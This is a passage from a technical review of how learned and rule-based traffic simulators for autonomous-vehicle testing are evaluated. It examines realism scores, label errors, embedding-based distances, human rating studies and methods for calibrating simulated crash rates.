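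They also tried rewarding safety directly and compared the results on a fifth of the validation scenes.

| Reward used after imitation training | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Avoiding collisions and road departures | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

Training on the safety reward cut collisions by a fifth without changing the realism score. On the full validation set, the score fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. Training on the realism score cut collisions by the same amount but raised the score, so the collision rate can't explain the difference in score between the two training methods.

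These rates also look less alarming beside the recordings. The simulator's off-road rate is 14.71 per cent, but the labels show human drivers leaving the road in 16.3 per cent of cases. Its collision rate fell from 5.67 to 4.53 per cent, close to the 4.2 per cent in the labels, where nearly all the collisions are false. The two studies used different scenes and may count somewhat differently. Still, a simulator that matched the recordings perfectly would register collisions at about the same rate as the labels, and training on the score does not discourage this.

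Neither project has yet shown that realism improved along with the score. SMART-R1's best-of-32 path error fell from 1.307 to 1.289 metres, which is encouraging because the error isn't part of the reward, but it is a poor measure of how often each behaviour occurs. RLFTSim's error barely changed. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for realism, and that scores may have levelled off recently partly because of faults in the metric.

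A quick first check would be to split the test scenes by whether the recording contains a collision or off-road flag. If the gain comes mostly from the flagged scenes, the model has probably learned the labelling errors. Stronger evidence would come from behaviour that the score doesn't include, such as headways, lane-change rates and the gaps that drivers accept when merging. An analyst could use the distances described earlier to compare this behaviour with recordings from another source, before and after the extra training. Drone recordings would suit this because their labels are unlikely to share the errors of a sensor car. If those distances shrink too, the traffic has also become more realistic in behaviour that the reward didn't cover.

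### From eight seconds to sixty

Many simulated tests last much longer than eight seconds. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared two learned simulators with the rule-based simulator SUMO over both eight and sixty seconds. To do this, Liang built a converter that turns Waymo's maps into SUMO road networks and sets each driver's preferred speed from the first second of the recording.

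| Simulator | Realism score, 8 seconds | Collision rate, 60 seconds | Off-road rate, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

The eight-second ranking only partly holds over a minute. TrafficBots beat SUMO over eight seconds, but over a minute its collision rate was more than 50 times SUMO's. SMART still had a lower collision rate than SUMO, but it fell behind SUMO at staying on the road. Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable than the learned simulators over long periods. The evidence clearly supports this for TrafficBots but is mixed for SMART.

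Liang's examples show why a short test misses these failures. In one SMART run, traffic at a large junction behaves sensibly for about 48 seconds, but then cars turning left fail to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collide. In a TrafficBots run, a car leaves the road at 30 seconds and is still moving around off-road at 50 seconds.

The sixty-second rates measure stability, not realism. Waymo's scenes last about nine seconds, so there is no recorded minute to compare with, and a simulator that parked every car would get zero on both rates. SUMO also has an advantage on the off-road rate because its cars follow lanes by design. The converter keeps parked cars still, and cars it can't place on the road network either stay still or continue at their last recorded speed and turning rate. Testing realism over longer periods requires longer recordings, like the drone footage of Athens that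 Guo and colleagues used.

### Matching recordings or grading drivers

Defenders of WOSAC can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that Montali and colleagues built it to measure how well simulated behaviour matches recorded behaviour. Cornelisse accepts that they never presented it as a test of driving systems. By the standard of realism, an agent that never makes mistakes should lose points, and a model that collides more may deserve a higher score if the rest of its driving is closer to the recordings.

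A result from Wang and colleagues supports this defence. They applied two older reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and A2C, to their basic model. Collision rates fell from 12.4 per cent to 8.7 with REINFORCE and 7.5 with A2C, but realism scores also fell, from 0.724 to 0.694 and 0.703. Label errors may have contributed but are probably not the main cause. The average path error hardly changed, while the error of the best rollout rose from 1.32 metres to more than 2, which means the rollouts had bunched together. The cars were safer partly because they had stopped doing many of the things real drivers do, so the lower realism scores were justified.

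The defence doesn't cover false labels, because reproducing them doesn't match anyone's behaviour. It also doesn't cover the treatment of timing and severity, since when drivers brake and how fast they are going when they crash are both part of their behaviour.

Cornelisse describes sim agents as engineering tools, whose users need to find out what went wrong and fix it. The score alone doesn't identify the problem. A score of 0.72 could come from unrealistic speeds, too many collisions or faulty labels, each of which needs a different response.

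### Proposed repairs

The easiest fix is to deal with the known label errors. Cornelisse's cleaned dataset leaves out every flagged scene, but this also removes real departures from the road and the good data in the rest of each scene. Leaving out only the affected feature for the affected road user would be better. Taking a plain average over road users would also stop one bad label from dominating a scene, though it would equally reduce the penalty for a simulator's real failures.

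Building separate histograms for each two-second stretch could fix the timing problem. At ten readings a second, 32 rollouts supply 640 values per stretch, which is enough for 20 bins. A driver could then brake somewhat early or late without penalty, but not four seconds late. Cornelisse also proposes smoothing the histograms, so that a tiny change in a distance doesn't sharply change its likelihood, and dividing each score by the score of copied recordings. Dividing would make different sets of scenes easier to compare, but it wouldn't change what the score measures.

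Cornelisse mainly proposes removing collisions and road departures from the realism score and treating them as hard limits on ordinary driving. This suits developers who need everyday traffic without false crashes, but it would be wrong for estimating crash rates, because a simulator with no collisions is as misleading as one with too many. Publishing the simulated rates beside the recorded ones, with no fixed pass mark, would serve both uses. Impact speeds, which the self-play study reports, could be added to measure severity.

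Separate rates are useful only if everyone counts the same way, and at present they don't. Versions of SMART have off-road rates of 2.06 per cent over sixty seconds in Liang's tests, 15.14 per cent over eight seconds in tests by Ahmadi and colleagues, and 53.5 per cent when Cornelisse and colleagues let SMART drive every vehicle. The versions differ, but hardly by enough to explain such a wide range. Researchers who publish a rate should therefore state which road users it covers, how long they drove and what counts as leaving the road.

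The most ambitious fix is to compare whole scenes instead of one road user at a time. Suppose two cars reach a junction together. In real traffic, exactly one crosses while the other waits, and each goes first half the time. In a faulty simulator, each car decides independently whether to go, so both go in a quarter of the rollouts and both wait in another quarter. Each car still goes half the time, so its speeds, taken alone, can match the recordings. The collision feature may catch the rollouts in which both go, but those in which both wait look harmless. Counting how many of the two cars crossed reveals the fault. The count is always one in real traffic, but in the simulator it is zero, one or two with shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which gives a total variation distance of 0.5.

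Pei and colleagues present a rollout in which two cars wait for each other as one example of SMART-R1's realistic variety. Drivers do sometimes hesitate, so the rollout may well be realistic, but only a count over many similar junctions could show whether the simulated cars hesitate too often. Cornelisse asks for benchmarks built on this kind of behaviour, including yielding and the gaps that drivers accept.

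Scene-wide distances are also less affected by label errors. When an analyst compares total rates over many scenes, an error-free driver is only 0.042 away from the recordings on collisions, and the analyst can subtract a known rate of false labels. Neither is possible when the program scores one scene at a time and nobody knows which flags are false. However, totals can match even when the behaviour occurs in the wrong situations, as with the cut-ins that moved from long gaps to short ones. Grouping similar scenes before comparing them reduces this risk, but each group needs enough recordings to give a stable distribution.

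## Judging whole scenarios by coverage, learned features and human raters

Suppose a developer has recordings of 231 cut-ins and wants to generate 10,000 for testing. The generator can fail in several ways. It can make cars jump sideways in a way no driver could. It can repeat the same gentle cut-in, which is plausible but tests very little. Or it can return each of the 231 recordings about 43 times. These are real cut-ins, but the developer already had them, and real traffic will include many that differ from all 231.

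A useful set of scenarios therefore has to be plausible, varied and more than a copy of recorded driving. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coverage from diversity. Coverage is how fully a set of scenarios addresses the conditions a system is designed for, such as road types, speeds and weather. Diversity is how much the scenarios differ from one another. A thousand different motorway cut-ins are diverse but don't cover city driving. Both properties differ from exposure, which is the likelihood of meeting a scenario on the road.

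### The scenario representativeness metric

*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) combines all three requirements in a single score. The metric compares generated scenarios with the recordings used to build the generator and with others held back for testing. The data came from 63 hours in which 20 people drove one sensor-equipped car along a set route, mostly on motorways. The recordings contain 1,150 cases of the car ahead slowing down and 289 cut-ins.

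The first step is to describe each scenario as a list of numbers. A braking car takes 53 numbers: its acceleration at 50 evenly spaced moments, its initial speed, the initial time gap and the duration. A cut-in takes 103, because the list gives both the speed and the sideways position of the other car at each moment. Each number is then divided by its standard deviation, and the 50 accelerations are scaled down so that together they count as much as one of the other quantities.

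The generator then compresses each list with singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most between scenarios. For braking cars, four combinations retain 90 per cent of the variation. To make a new scenario, it picks a recorded one at random, shifts its four values by small random amounts and expands the result into a full list. Statisticians call this sampling from a kernel density estimate.

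The last step is the score. The program builds the generator from 80 per cent of the recordings (T), generates 10,000 scenarios (G) and measures how far these are from T and from the held-out recordings (H). Both measurements use the Wasserstein distance W, the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. The score is

M = W(H, G) + β × [W(H, G) − W(T, G)]

with β = 0.25, and lower is better. The first term rises when the generated scenarios are implausible or too uniform. The term in brackets is the penalty for copying. A generator that has learned the general pattern should be about equally far from T and H, which makes the penalty small. Copies of T are very close to T but no closer to H, so their penalty is large.

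For braking cars, copies of the training recordings scored 0.967 and the generator scored 0.843 (medians over 200 random splits). The two were about equally far from the held-out recordings, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the difference in score. That distance was about 0.8, calculated from the 0.967 score. Because the copies are recordings, 0.8 is also roughly the real-to-real baseline recommended earlier. The generated scenarios were therefore about as close to new recordings as other recordings were, and most of the 0.843 reflects limited samples.

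Because the penalty decides the ranking, its weight needs a justification. To find one, de Gelder and colleagues treated their generator as the real world and drew artificial training and test recordings from it, along with 10,000 further scenarios that gave a much more accurate measure of distance. The plain distance ranked copying above generating new scenarios on the small test set, but below it on the large one. With the penalty weight β set to 0.25, the correlation between the score and the large-sample distance rose from 0.974 to about 0.99 for braking cars and from 0.824 to about 0.99 for cut-ins. This test somewhat favours their method because the artificial world came from the same kind of generator. They say they don't yet know why a weight of about a quarter works.

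They also scored other ways of generating scenarios.

| Method | Braking car | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed values, drawn together from the density estimate | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| The same, with each value drawn independently | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Compressed values, drawn together from a normal distribution | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed curve shapes (four variants) | 2.31 to 4.76 | 1.67 to 1.71 |

The fixed shapes did badly. For braking cars, one reason is that the shapes have zero acceleration at the start and end of the scenario, whereas the average recorded car was already braking at 0.4 metres per second squared at the start and still braking at 0.8 at the end. For cut-ins, the compressed methods were nearly tied because the generator had only 231 training examples and so had to use larger random shifts, which blurred the differences between the methods.

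The other car follows a fixed path in these scenarios, so the metric doesn't test reactions. The random split puts the same drivers and route in both sets, so a good (low) score shows only that the scenarios resemble more driving of that kind. If the recordings contain no emergency stops or reckless cut-ins, the generator is unlikely to produce any. The held-out recordings would probably lack them too, so the score wouldn't reveal the omission.

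### Distances on learned features

A list of 53 numbers can describe one braking car, but a street scene may contain 40 road users in no particular order. A common solution is to run each scene through a neural network trained for another task, such as predicting motion, and use the numbers it computes internally. The list of these numbers, called an embedding, has a fixed length, and similar scenes should have similar embeddings.

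The best-known distance between embeddings comes from image generation. The Fréchet distance fits one normal distribution to the real embeddings and another to the generated ones, then compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

F = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², which is zero whenever the means and standard deviations match. Suppose half of real cars drive at 10 metres per second and half at 30, so their speeds have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. If the simulated speeds form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the Fréchet distance is zero, even though about two thirds of the simulated cars drive at speeds between 10 and 30 and no real cars do.

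*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* uses this distance to test PHASE, a model from the company PlusAI that drives cars and articulated lorries in simulated motorway traffic. PHASE was trained by self-play in computer-generated scenes, without recorded driving. The team took 33,398 trajectories from private motorway recordings, ran corresponding simulations with PHASE and with the Intelligent Driver Model, and passed the recorded and simulated trajectories through the encoder of a motion-prediction network.

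The Fréchet distance to the recordings was 5.52 for PHASE, 13 per cent lower than the 6.35 for the Intelligent Driver Model. Energy distance, which compares the gaps between real and simulated embeddings with the gaps inside each group, was 20 per cent lower for PHASE. Maximum mean discrepancy was also lower for PHASE at every kernel width tested. These results are consistent evidence that PHASE is closer to real traffic, at least as this network represents it. However, the paper doesn't report the Fréchet distance between two sets of real recordings, so the 5.52 has no baseline.

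### Precision and recall

A single distance can't show whether a simulator produces unrealistic behaviour or leaves out real behaviour. Precision and recall measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real samples that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. The usual method marks out each region by drawing a sphere around every sample in it, just large enough to reach that sample's kth nearest neighbour (often the third), and combining the spheres.

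This method is sensitive to outliers. A recording with a false collision may have only distant neighbours and therefore a very large sphere, and any strange simulated driving inside it counts as realistic. Density, a later alternative to precision, counts how many real spheres contain each generated sample, so a sample near a lone outlier scores low. Coverage, the matching alternative to recall, is the share of real samples whose sphere contains at least one generated sample. It is unrelated to coverage of a system's operating conditions. Probabilistic versions of precision and recall give partial credit that decreases with distance.

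PHASE had a precision of 0.9690, against 0.9684 for the Intelligent Driver Model. That difference is about 20 trajectories in 33,398, which is smaller than chance variation. Both had a recall of 0.9999. The Intelligent Driver Model ignores neighbouring lanes, so its near-perfect recall suggests that the measure has reached its ceiling. This may be because the embeddings mainly reflect the road and starting positions, which a recording and its simulation may share.

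Like the best-of-many path error, recall is also largely insensitive to how often behaviors occur. It can stay high when simulated drivers cut in twice as often as real ones. Exact copies of the recordings score 1 on both precision and recall, so a separate check for copying is still needed.

For the master's thesis *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, Fauth (2025) tried these measures on seven simulators, using about 1,000 trajectories from 200 Waymo scenes. Traffic research has no generally accepted encoder, so Fauth used the minimum and maximum of each of the ten features in the Waymo score instead of a learned embedding. The table shows results from the probabilistic versions of the measures for five of the simulators.

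| Simulator | Waymo score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.371 | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| Constant velocity at half speed | 0.466 | 0.286 | 0.088 |
| Intelligent Driver Model on lane centre lines | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| SMART, training stopped early | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.706 |
| SMART | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.689 |

The two constant-velocity rows show why it helps to measure precision and recall separately. Halving the speed raises the Waymo score by almost 0.1, but only precision improves, because slower cars hit fewer things and leave the road less often. Recall falls slightly, since the cars still only go straight.

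Fauth also suggests that full training made SMART more precise but less varied. The evidence for this is weaker, because the recall difference of 0.017 corresponds to about 17 trajectories in 1,000 and could be due to chance. With fewer scenes, neighbours are further apart, so the spheres grow and most scores rise, typically by up to 0.1, so comparisons are fair only between samples of the same size.

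### Errors that the features hide

A distance between embeddings can reflect only the differences that the embeddings retain. Suppose a network gives almost the same embedding to two cars that pass 20 centimetres apart and two cars that overlap by 20 centimetres, because the difference rarely helps it predict where they will go next. A simulator full of collisions could then score as well as one full of near-misses on Fréchet distance, precision and recall. The PHASE results come from one network, and using a network that retains different details might have changed the ranking of the simulators.

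Fauth's tests show how much the description of a scene can matter, although they don't compare networks. Fauth measured the distance from simulated to recorded trajectories in four ways, all based on the same ten features. Wasserstein distances between histograms clearly separated trajectories with a false collision or road departure from the rest. A description using each feature's minimum, mean and maximum hardly separated the two groups. In a brief collision, the maximum of the collision flag changes from 0 to 1, but its mean over the whole trajectory barely changes. Adding the mean to the minimum and maximum therefore cuts the collision's contribution to the squared distance by about a third.

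Summarising a whole scene with one set of numbers loses even more information. Fauth pooled the features of all road users, typically 40 to 50 per scene and many of them parked. With these pooled features, SMART's precision was higher in scenes where a simple program had placed the vehicles at random (0.66) than in scenes that started from the recorded positions (0.63), although its recall was lower (0.47 against 0.59). But when each trajectory was scored separately, constant velocity did as well as the Intelligent Driver Model, because parked cars are so easy to match.

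Waymo's Scenario Generation challenge also pools all the road users in a scene. Fauth's team exploited a flaw in the challenge's reference data, which contains more false collisions in recordings with many pedestrians. In scenes with more than four pedestrians, the team deliberately made every second pedestrian collide, which raised the score from 0.616 to 0.624 in tests on 430 scenes. The entry came third of the four that published results, ahead of a neural network with 4.6 million parameters.

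Evaluators can test the embedding by deliberately damaging some recordings, for instance by shortening the gaps, delaying every reaction by a second or making cars overlap. If the distance doesn't rise clearly above the real-to-real baseline, the embedding can't detect that kind of error. Repeating the comparison with a second network, trained on different data for a different task, may reveal errors that the first one misses.

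### Asking people

Human raters can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes a "driving Turing test" in which 21 people watched ten videos of motorway merging. Some videos replayed recordings, and others showed cars driven by a rule-based model fitted to recordings. The participants had to say which were real, and their reported accuracy was 55.71 per cent.

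The published counts don't match this figure. They are 60 real and 59 synthetic videos identified correctly, 45 real videos mistaken for synthetic and 49 synthetic videos mistaken for real. These add up to 213 answers, but 21 people watching ten videos each would give only 210. The 55.71 per cent figure matches 117 correct answers out of 210. The real videos account for 105 answers, as expected if each person watched five, so the three extra answers are probably for synthetic videos.

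With either total, the result doesn't differ clearly from guessing. If everyone had guessed at random, a result at least as far from half would occur about 11 per cent of the time for 117 out of 210, and about 10 per cent of the time for 119 out of 213. Both are above the usual 5 per cent threshold. People may still have been able to tell the videos apart. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 62 per cent, and if people could pick correctly 55 per cent of the time, a study of this size would detect it only about three times in ten. These calculations treat the answers as independent, but they came from 21 people judging the same ten videos, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

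*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative design. In the study, 51 people with a background in transport engineering or a related field rated the realism of 12 clips from 1 to 5. The clips showed four encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian, each in three versions: recorded movements, movements generated by the team's model, and movements produced by the default controller of the simulator CARLA. CARLA rendered all the clips from above, so raters couldn't use picture quality to tell the versions apart. The team excluded seven people whose ratings looked inattentive or biased, which left 44.

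The generated clips averaged 0.010 points below the recorded ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.16. This is well inside the half-point margin the team had set for treating the two as equivalent. The default controller scored about 1.6 points below both, so the raters could recognise poor behaviour. The 2021 test had no deliberately poor version, so it can't show whether its participants would have noticed bad merging.

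Pu and colleagues call the generated behaviour indistinguishable from real behaviour, but they didn't ask raters to guess which clips were real. Two clips can seem equally realistic and still be easy to tell apart. The comparison also used only four encounters, so a different four could have changed the result. One recorded clip averaged 4.37, while the generated clips were all between 3.96 and 4.08. For the overall averages to be almost equal, the other three recorded clips must have averaged about 3.9, lower than any generated clip.

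Realism ratings can also depend on who the raters are. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), 50 people experienced test drives in two simulators, partly through virtual-reality headsets, and their judgements of realism varied with age. They rated the drives as a whole, so age may have a different effect when people judge only how other road users behave.

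In a short clip, people can see a car slide sideways, stop abruptly for no reason or react too late to a pedestrian. Pu and colleagues attribute the default controller's low ratings to late reactions and abrupt stops. But raters can't judge from a clip how often an event happens, because they don't see the occasions when it didn't occur. A very tight cut-in looks the same whether the simulator produces it once in ten scenes or once in a thousand. To reliably tell a rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, someone would have to count events in about 2,300 clips from each source, which would take nearly 13 hours in total at ten seconds a clip.

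Pu and colleagues used their model to generate a dataset for testing emergencies, so the time to collision falls below five seconds in all 198,157 of its encounters. It falls that low in only 25 per cent of the encounters they examined in Argoverse 2, and 56 per cent in TGSIM, a set of recordings from Chicago and Washington. Each generated encounter could look entirely natural to a rater, even though such close encounters are far more common in the dataset than in the recordings.

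## Checking crash and near-miss rates

Crashes are so rare that a simulator can get their frequency badly wrong while its ordinary traffic looks right. Michigan records about 3 crashes per million miles, or one every 330,000 miles. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour would take about 11,000 hours to cover that distance, which is about 400 million steps in a simulator that runs ten steps a second. If a learned model causes a crash once every million steps, its speeds and gaps can still match the recordings as closely as anyone can measure, but its cars will crash about 400 times too often.

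Learned models tend to err in this direction because recordings contain almost no crashes and few narrow escapes, so a model has little evidence of what drivers do in the last second before either. Rule-based traffic tends to err the other way, because drivers who always keep a safe gap and never look away cause hardly any crashes. This may be why the vehicle tested in SUMO in 2021 had none in 5 million short drives. Adding random variation to the drivers' behaviour helps only if it produces extreme actions often enough. In a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 1.7 million draws. If real drivers brake or swerve that sharply once in 10,000 moments, a simulator using this distribution misses nearly all of these actions, even though 99.99 per cent of its histogram can be correct.

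### What to count

| Check | Calculation | What a mismatch can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | crashes divided by the distance all vehicles drive | drivers who make too many or too few serious mistakes |
| Crash type | shares of rear-end, angle, sideswipe and other crashes | mistakes of the wrong kind |
| Severity | change in a vehicle's velocity on impact (delta-v) | wrong speeds, or too little braking before impact |
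| Near-miss distance | distances between vehicles that come close | drivers who pass too close or leave too much room |
| Time to collision | seconds until impact at present speed and course | late or weak reactions |
| Post-encroachment time | seconds between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it | drivers who accept the wrong gaps when paths cross |

A simulator can have the correct crash rate but the wrong mix of crashes. If it has too many gentle rear-end bumps and too few side impacts at junctions, testing in it would be a poor way to learn how the ego vehicle handles junctions. Delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, helps to detect such errors. If a car at 10 metres per second runs into a stationary car of the same mass and the two move off together, each has a delta-v of 5 metres per second.

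Time to collision misses some close calls. Suppose two cars cross at a junction at constant speed, and one clears the crossing point half a second before the other arrives. They are never on course to collide, so time to collision is undefined, but the post-encroachment time is 0.5 seconds.

Near-misses are far more common than crashes, so the distribution of how close they come takes less data to measure. However, this distribution doesn't show how often near-misses happen. A simulator can match the recorded distribution perfectly while producing twice as many near-misses, so analysts should also count near-misses per mile.

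### NeuralNDE

The first large attempt to match these statistics was NeuralNDE, a learned traffic simulator. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) used it to model a busy two-lane Ann Arbor roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors tracked every vehicle 2.5 times a second, and data on real crashes came from police reports from 2016 to 2020.

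A neural network takes the last two seconds of every road user's movements and predicts a distribution of next moves, and the simulator samples from that distribution. With this network alone, vehicles crash far too often, so the simulator checks whether the sampled moves would make two vehicles overlap at the next step, 0.4 seconds later. If so, it either lets the crash happen or passes the moves to a second network trained to push the vehicles apart.

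The probability of letting a crash happen is set in two stages. The program begins with one acceptance probability for all crashes, runs the simulation and updates the probability:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

For example, if accepting 10 per cent of potential crashes gives 500 crashes per million kilometres and the real rate is 121, the next run accepts 2.4 per cent. The program repeats this adjustment until the simulated and real rates agree. It then sets a separate acceptance probability for each crash type. If rear-end crashes make up 40 per cent of the simulated crashes but 20 per cent of the real ones, the program halves their acceptance probability.

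Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 125 crashes per million kilometres, compared with 121 in reality. Yan and colleagues also found that the simulation closely matched real driving on crash type, severity, post-encroachment time and distances below 10 metres.

The crash rate and the mix of crash types are fitted, so their agreement with the records shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Knowing the real crash rate to within 3 per cent would also take about 4,300 crashes, far more than one roundabout has in five years. Severity is better evidence because the method doesn't adjust it directly, although correcting the mix of types probably helps it match. The near-miss results weren't fitted to crash records either, but the network was trained on recordings of the same roundabout. The ten-metre limit for near misses is also generous. Cars that queue at an entrance or travel side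 by side are often closer than that, so much of the near-miss sample is probably ordinary traffic.

The correction may also create near-misses. The second network acts when the vehicles are less than half a second from contact, so each rejected crash becomes a very close near-miss. If the program accepts one potential crash in a thousand, it produces 999 of these near-misses for every crash. They could still be too rare to change the overall distribution of post-encroachment times, which is another reason to count the closest encounters separately.

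All the evidence about real crashes comes from this one roundabout. The team built a second model for a German roundabout but used it only to check ordinary driving. For a small network with a junction and a roundabout, the "real" data was traffic simulated in SUMO.

### Adding human errors until the crashes match

In October 2026, a University of Michigan group that includes several of NeuralNDE's creators published a procedure that adds mistakes to ordinary traffic, whereas NeuralNDE removes surplus crashes from a model that has too many.

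In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every simulated driver a small chance at each step of starting to ignore one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. A driver who ignores the car ahead may run into it, and one who ignores a car in the next lane may cut in dangerously. Other lapses lead to conflicts at red lights, left turns and roundabouts.

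The next step is to find how often each error should occur. Let Aₖᵢ be the frequency of crash type k that error i causes at its present probability, and Iᵢ the factor by which to multiply that probability. The predicted frequency of crash type k is then

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

A linear optimisation program chooses the factors that minimise the total difference from the recorded frequencies Rₖ:

minimise Σₖ |R̂ₖ − Rₖ|, with each Iᵢ between 0.5 and 2

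Here is an invented example with two errors and two crash types, in crashes per million miles.

| Crash type | Caused by ignoring the car ahead | Caused by ignoring crossing traffic | Simulated total | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Angle | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The solution is to make drivers ignore the car ahead 1.5 times as often and crossing traffic 0.6 times as often. Rear-end crashes then come to 1.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8, and angle crashes come to 0.2 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.9.

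The calculation assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes. This is roughly true for small changes but not for large ones, for instance when both drivers in an encounter are distracted. The group therefore limits each adjustment to a factor between 0.5 and 2. After each adjustment, it runs the simulation again, measures the crash frequencies and repeats the optimisation. An error that should be ten times as common needs at least four rounds.

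The procedure draws on crash research that attributes about 41 per cent of crashes to recognition errors, 33 per cent to decision errors, 11 per cent to poor control of the vehicle and 7 per cent to sleep. Ignoring a neighbouring car, however, is most like a recognition error. A driver who sees the other car but misjudges its speed usually still brakes, but too late, while a driver who ignores it doesn't brake at all. The simulated impacts could therefore be too severe even if the number of crashes is right, so severity should be checked separately.

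The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the results. The simulated roads copy Mcity, the university's test facility, with six signalised junctions, three roundabouts and a short urban main road. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was close to Ann Arbor's.

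### A fitted target

The agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, although Liu and colleagues present it as confirmation. The optimisation adjusts the errors until each crash type has its recorded frequency, and the total is the sum over types. If the fit succeeds, the total will be right whether or not the simulated drivers behave like people. The agreement is a useful check that the procedure converged.

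Fitting the simulation to the real crash rate could even hide a fault in ordinary driving. Suppose the simulated drivers leave gaps twice as long as real ones. Distracted drivers would then hit the car ahead less often, and the optimisation would make more drivers distracted to bring the crash rate back up. The crash rate would be correct, but an ego vehicle in this traffic would meet too few drivers following closely and too many distracted ones. Liu and colleagues publish the simulated distributions of traffic density, speed and waiting time at lights, but they had no real data to compare them with, so they could not rule this out.

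The target is also questionable because 3.00 is an average for a whole state, including its motorways and rural roads, while Mcity is mostly junctions. The real rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout is 121 per million kilometres, or about 195 per million miles, which is 65 times the state average. That roundabout is unusually dangerous, but places where paths cross generally have more crashes per mile than open road. A realistic simulation of ordinary traffic on Mcity's streets might well have a rate far above 3. Nobody can look up the true figure because Mcity is closed to public traffic.

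Fitting the crash rate is still reasonable. Estimating how often an automated vehicle will crash requires other simulated drivers to make mistakes at about the right frequency, and an unfitted simulator may be wrong by a factor of hundreds. But the simulator then has to be tested on data that weren't used in the fit. One good test would be to keep the error frequencies fixed, simulate a different town, and compare its crash rate with local police records. Severity and near-misses would also be informative if they weren't used in the fit. The comparison of crash locations in Part II may already be partly independent, because the published optimisation targets crash types rather than crash locations.

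### How many miles a crash rate takes

Even a fair test needs enough crashes to estimate the crash rate precisely. If crashes happen independently, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96/√n of the rate, where n is the number of crashes. A margin of 20 per cent requires n = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 crashes. At 3 crashes per million miles, that takes about 32 million simulated miles.

| Margin of error | Crashes | Miles at 3 crashes per million |
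|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 5 million |
| 20% | 96 | 32 million |
| 10% | 384 | 128 million |
| 5% | 1,537 | 512 million |

These mileages are totals for all the simulated vehicles. One research simulator, described below, covers 10 million vehicle-kilometres in about four days on a workstation, so it would need three weeks to reach the 20 per cent margin. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the mileage needed.

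Rates for rarer types of crash take much more driving to estimate. If head-on crashes are 5 per cent of the total, estimating their rate to within 20 per cent takes 640 million miles. A short test can also make the crash rate look too low, since a simulator with a true rate of 3 crashes per million miles has a 5 per cent chance of running for a million miles without one.

The gap between 2.93 and 3.00 is 2.3 per cent. Estimating the simulated rate that precisely would take about 7,000 crashes and 2.4 billion miles. The published rate doesn't include the number of miles it is based on, so the two numbers may be close partly by luck.

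### A heavier tail instead of a correction

A third approach is to make the ordinary driving model produce the right number of crashes by itself. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, argue that most models get crashes wrong because they use the normal, or Gaussian, distribution for the unpredictable part of driving. They trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. They then measured how many predicted standard deviations the actual acceleration was from the mean, and fitted a curve to the results:

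probability of exceeding s standard deviations = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here *a* sets the scale, and *k*, which is negative, sets how slowly the tail shrinks. With the values fitted to Waymo's recordings (*a* = 4.1 and *k* = −0.23), about 3 per cent of accelerations are more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.00006 per cent under a Gaussian distribution.

They ran both versions in simulated traffic that started from highD scenes and compared the crash rates with a real rate of about 2 per million miles. The Gaussian version had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where about 71 would be expected, which decisively rules out a match with the real rate. The power law version had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which didn't differ significantly from the real rate (z = 0.88, where values beyond ±1.96 are significant).

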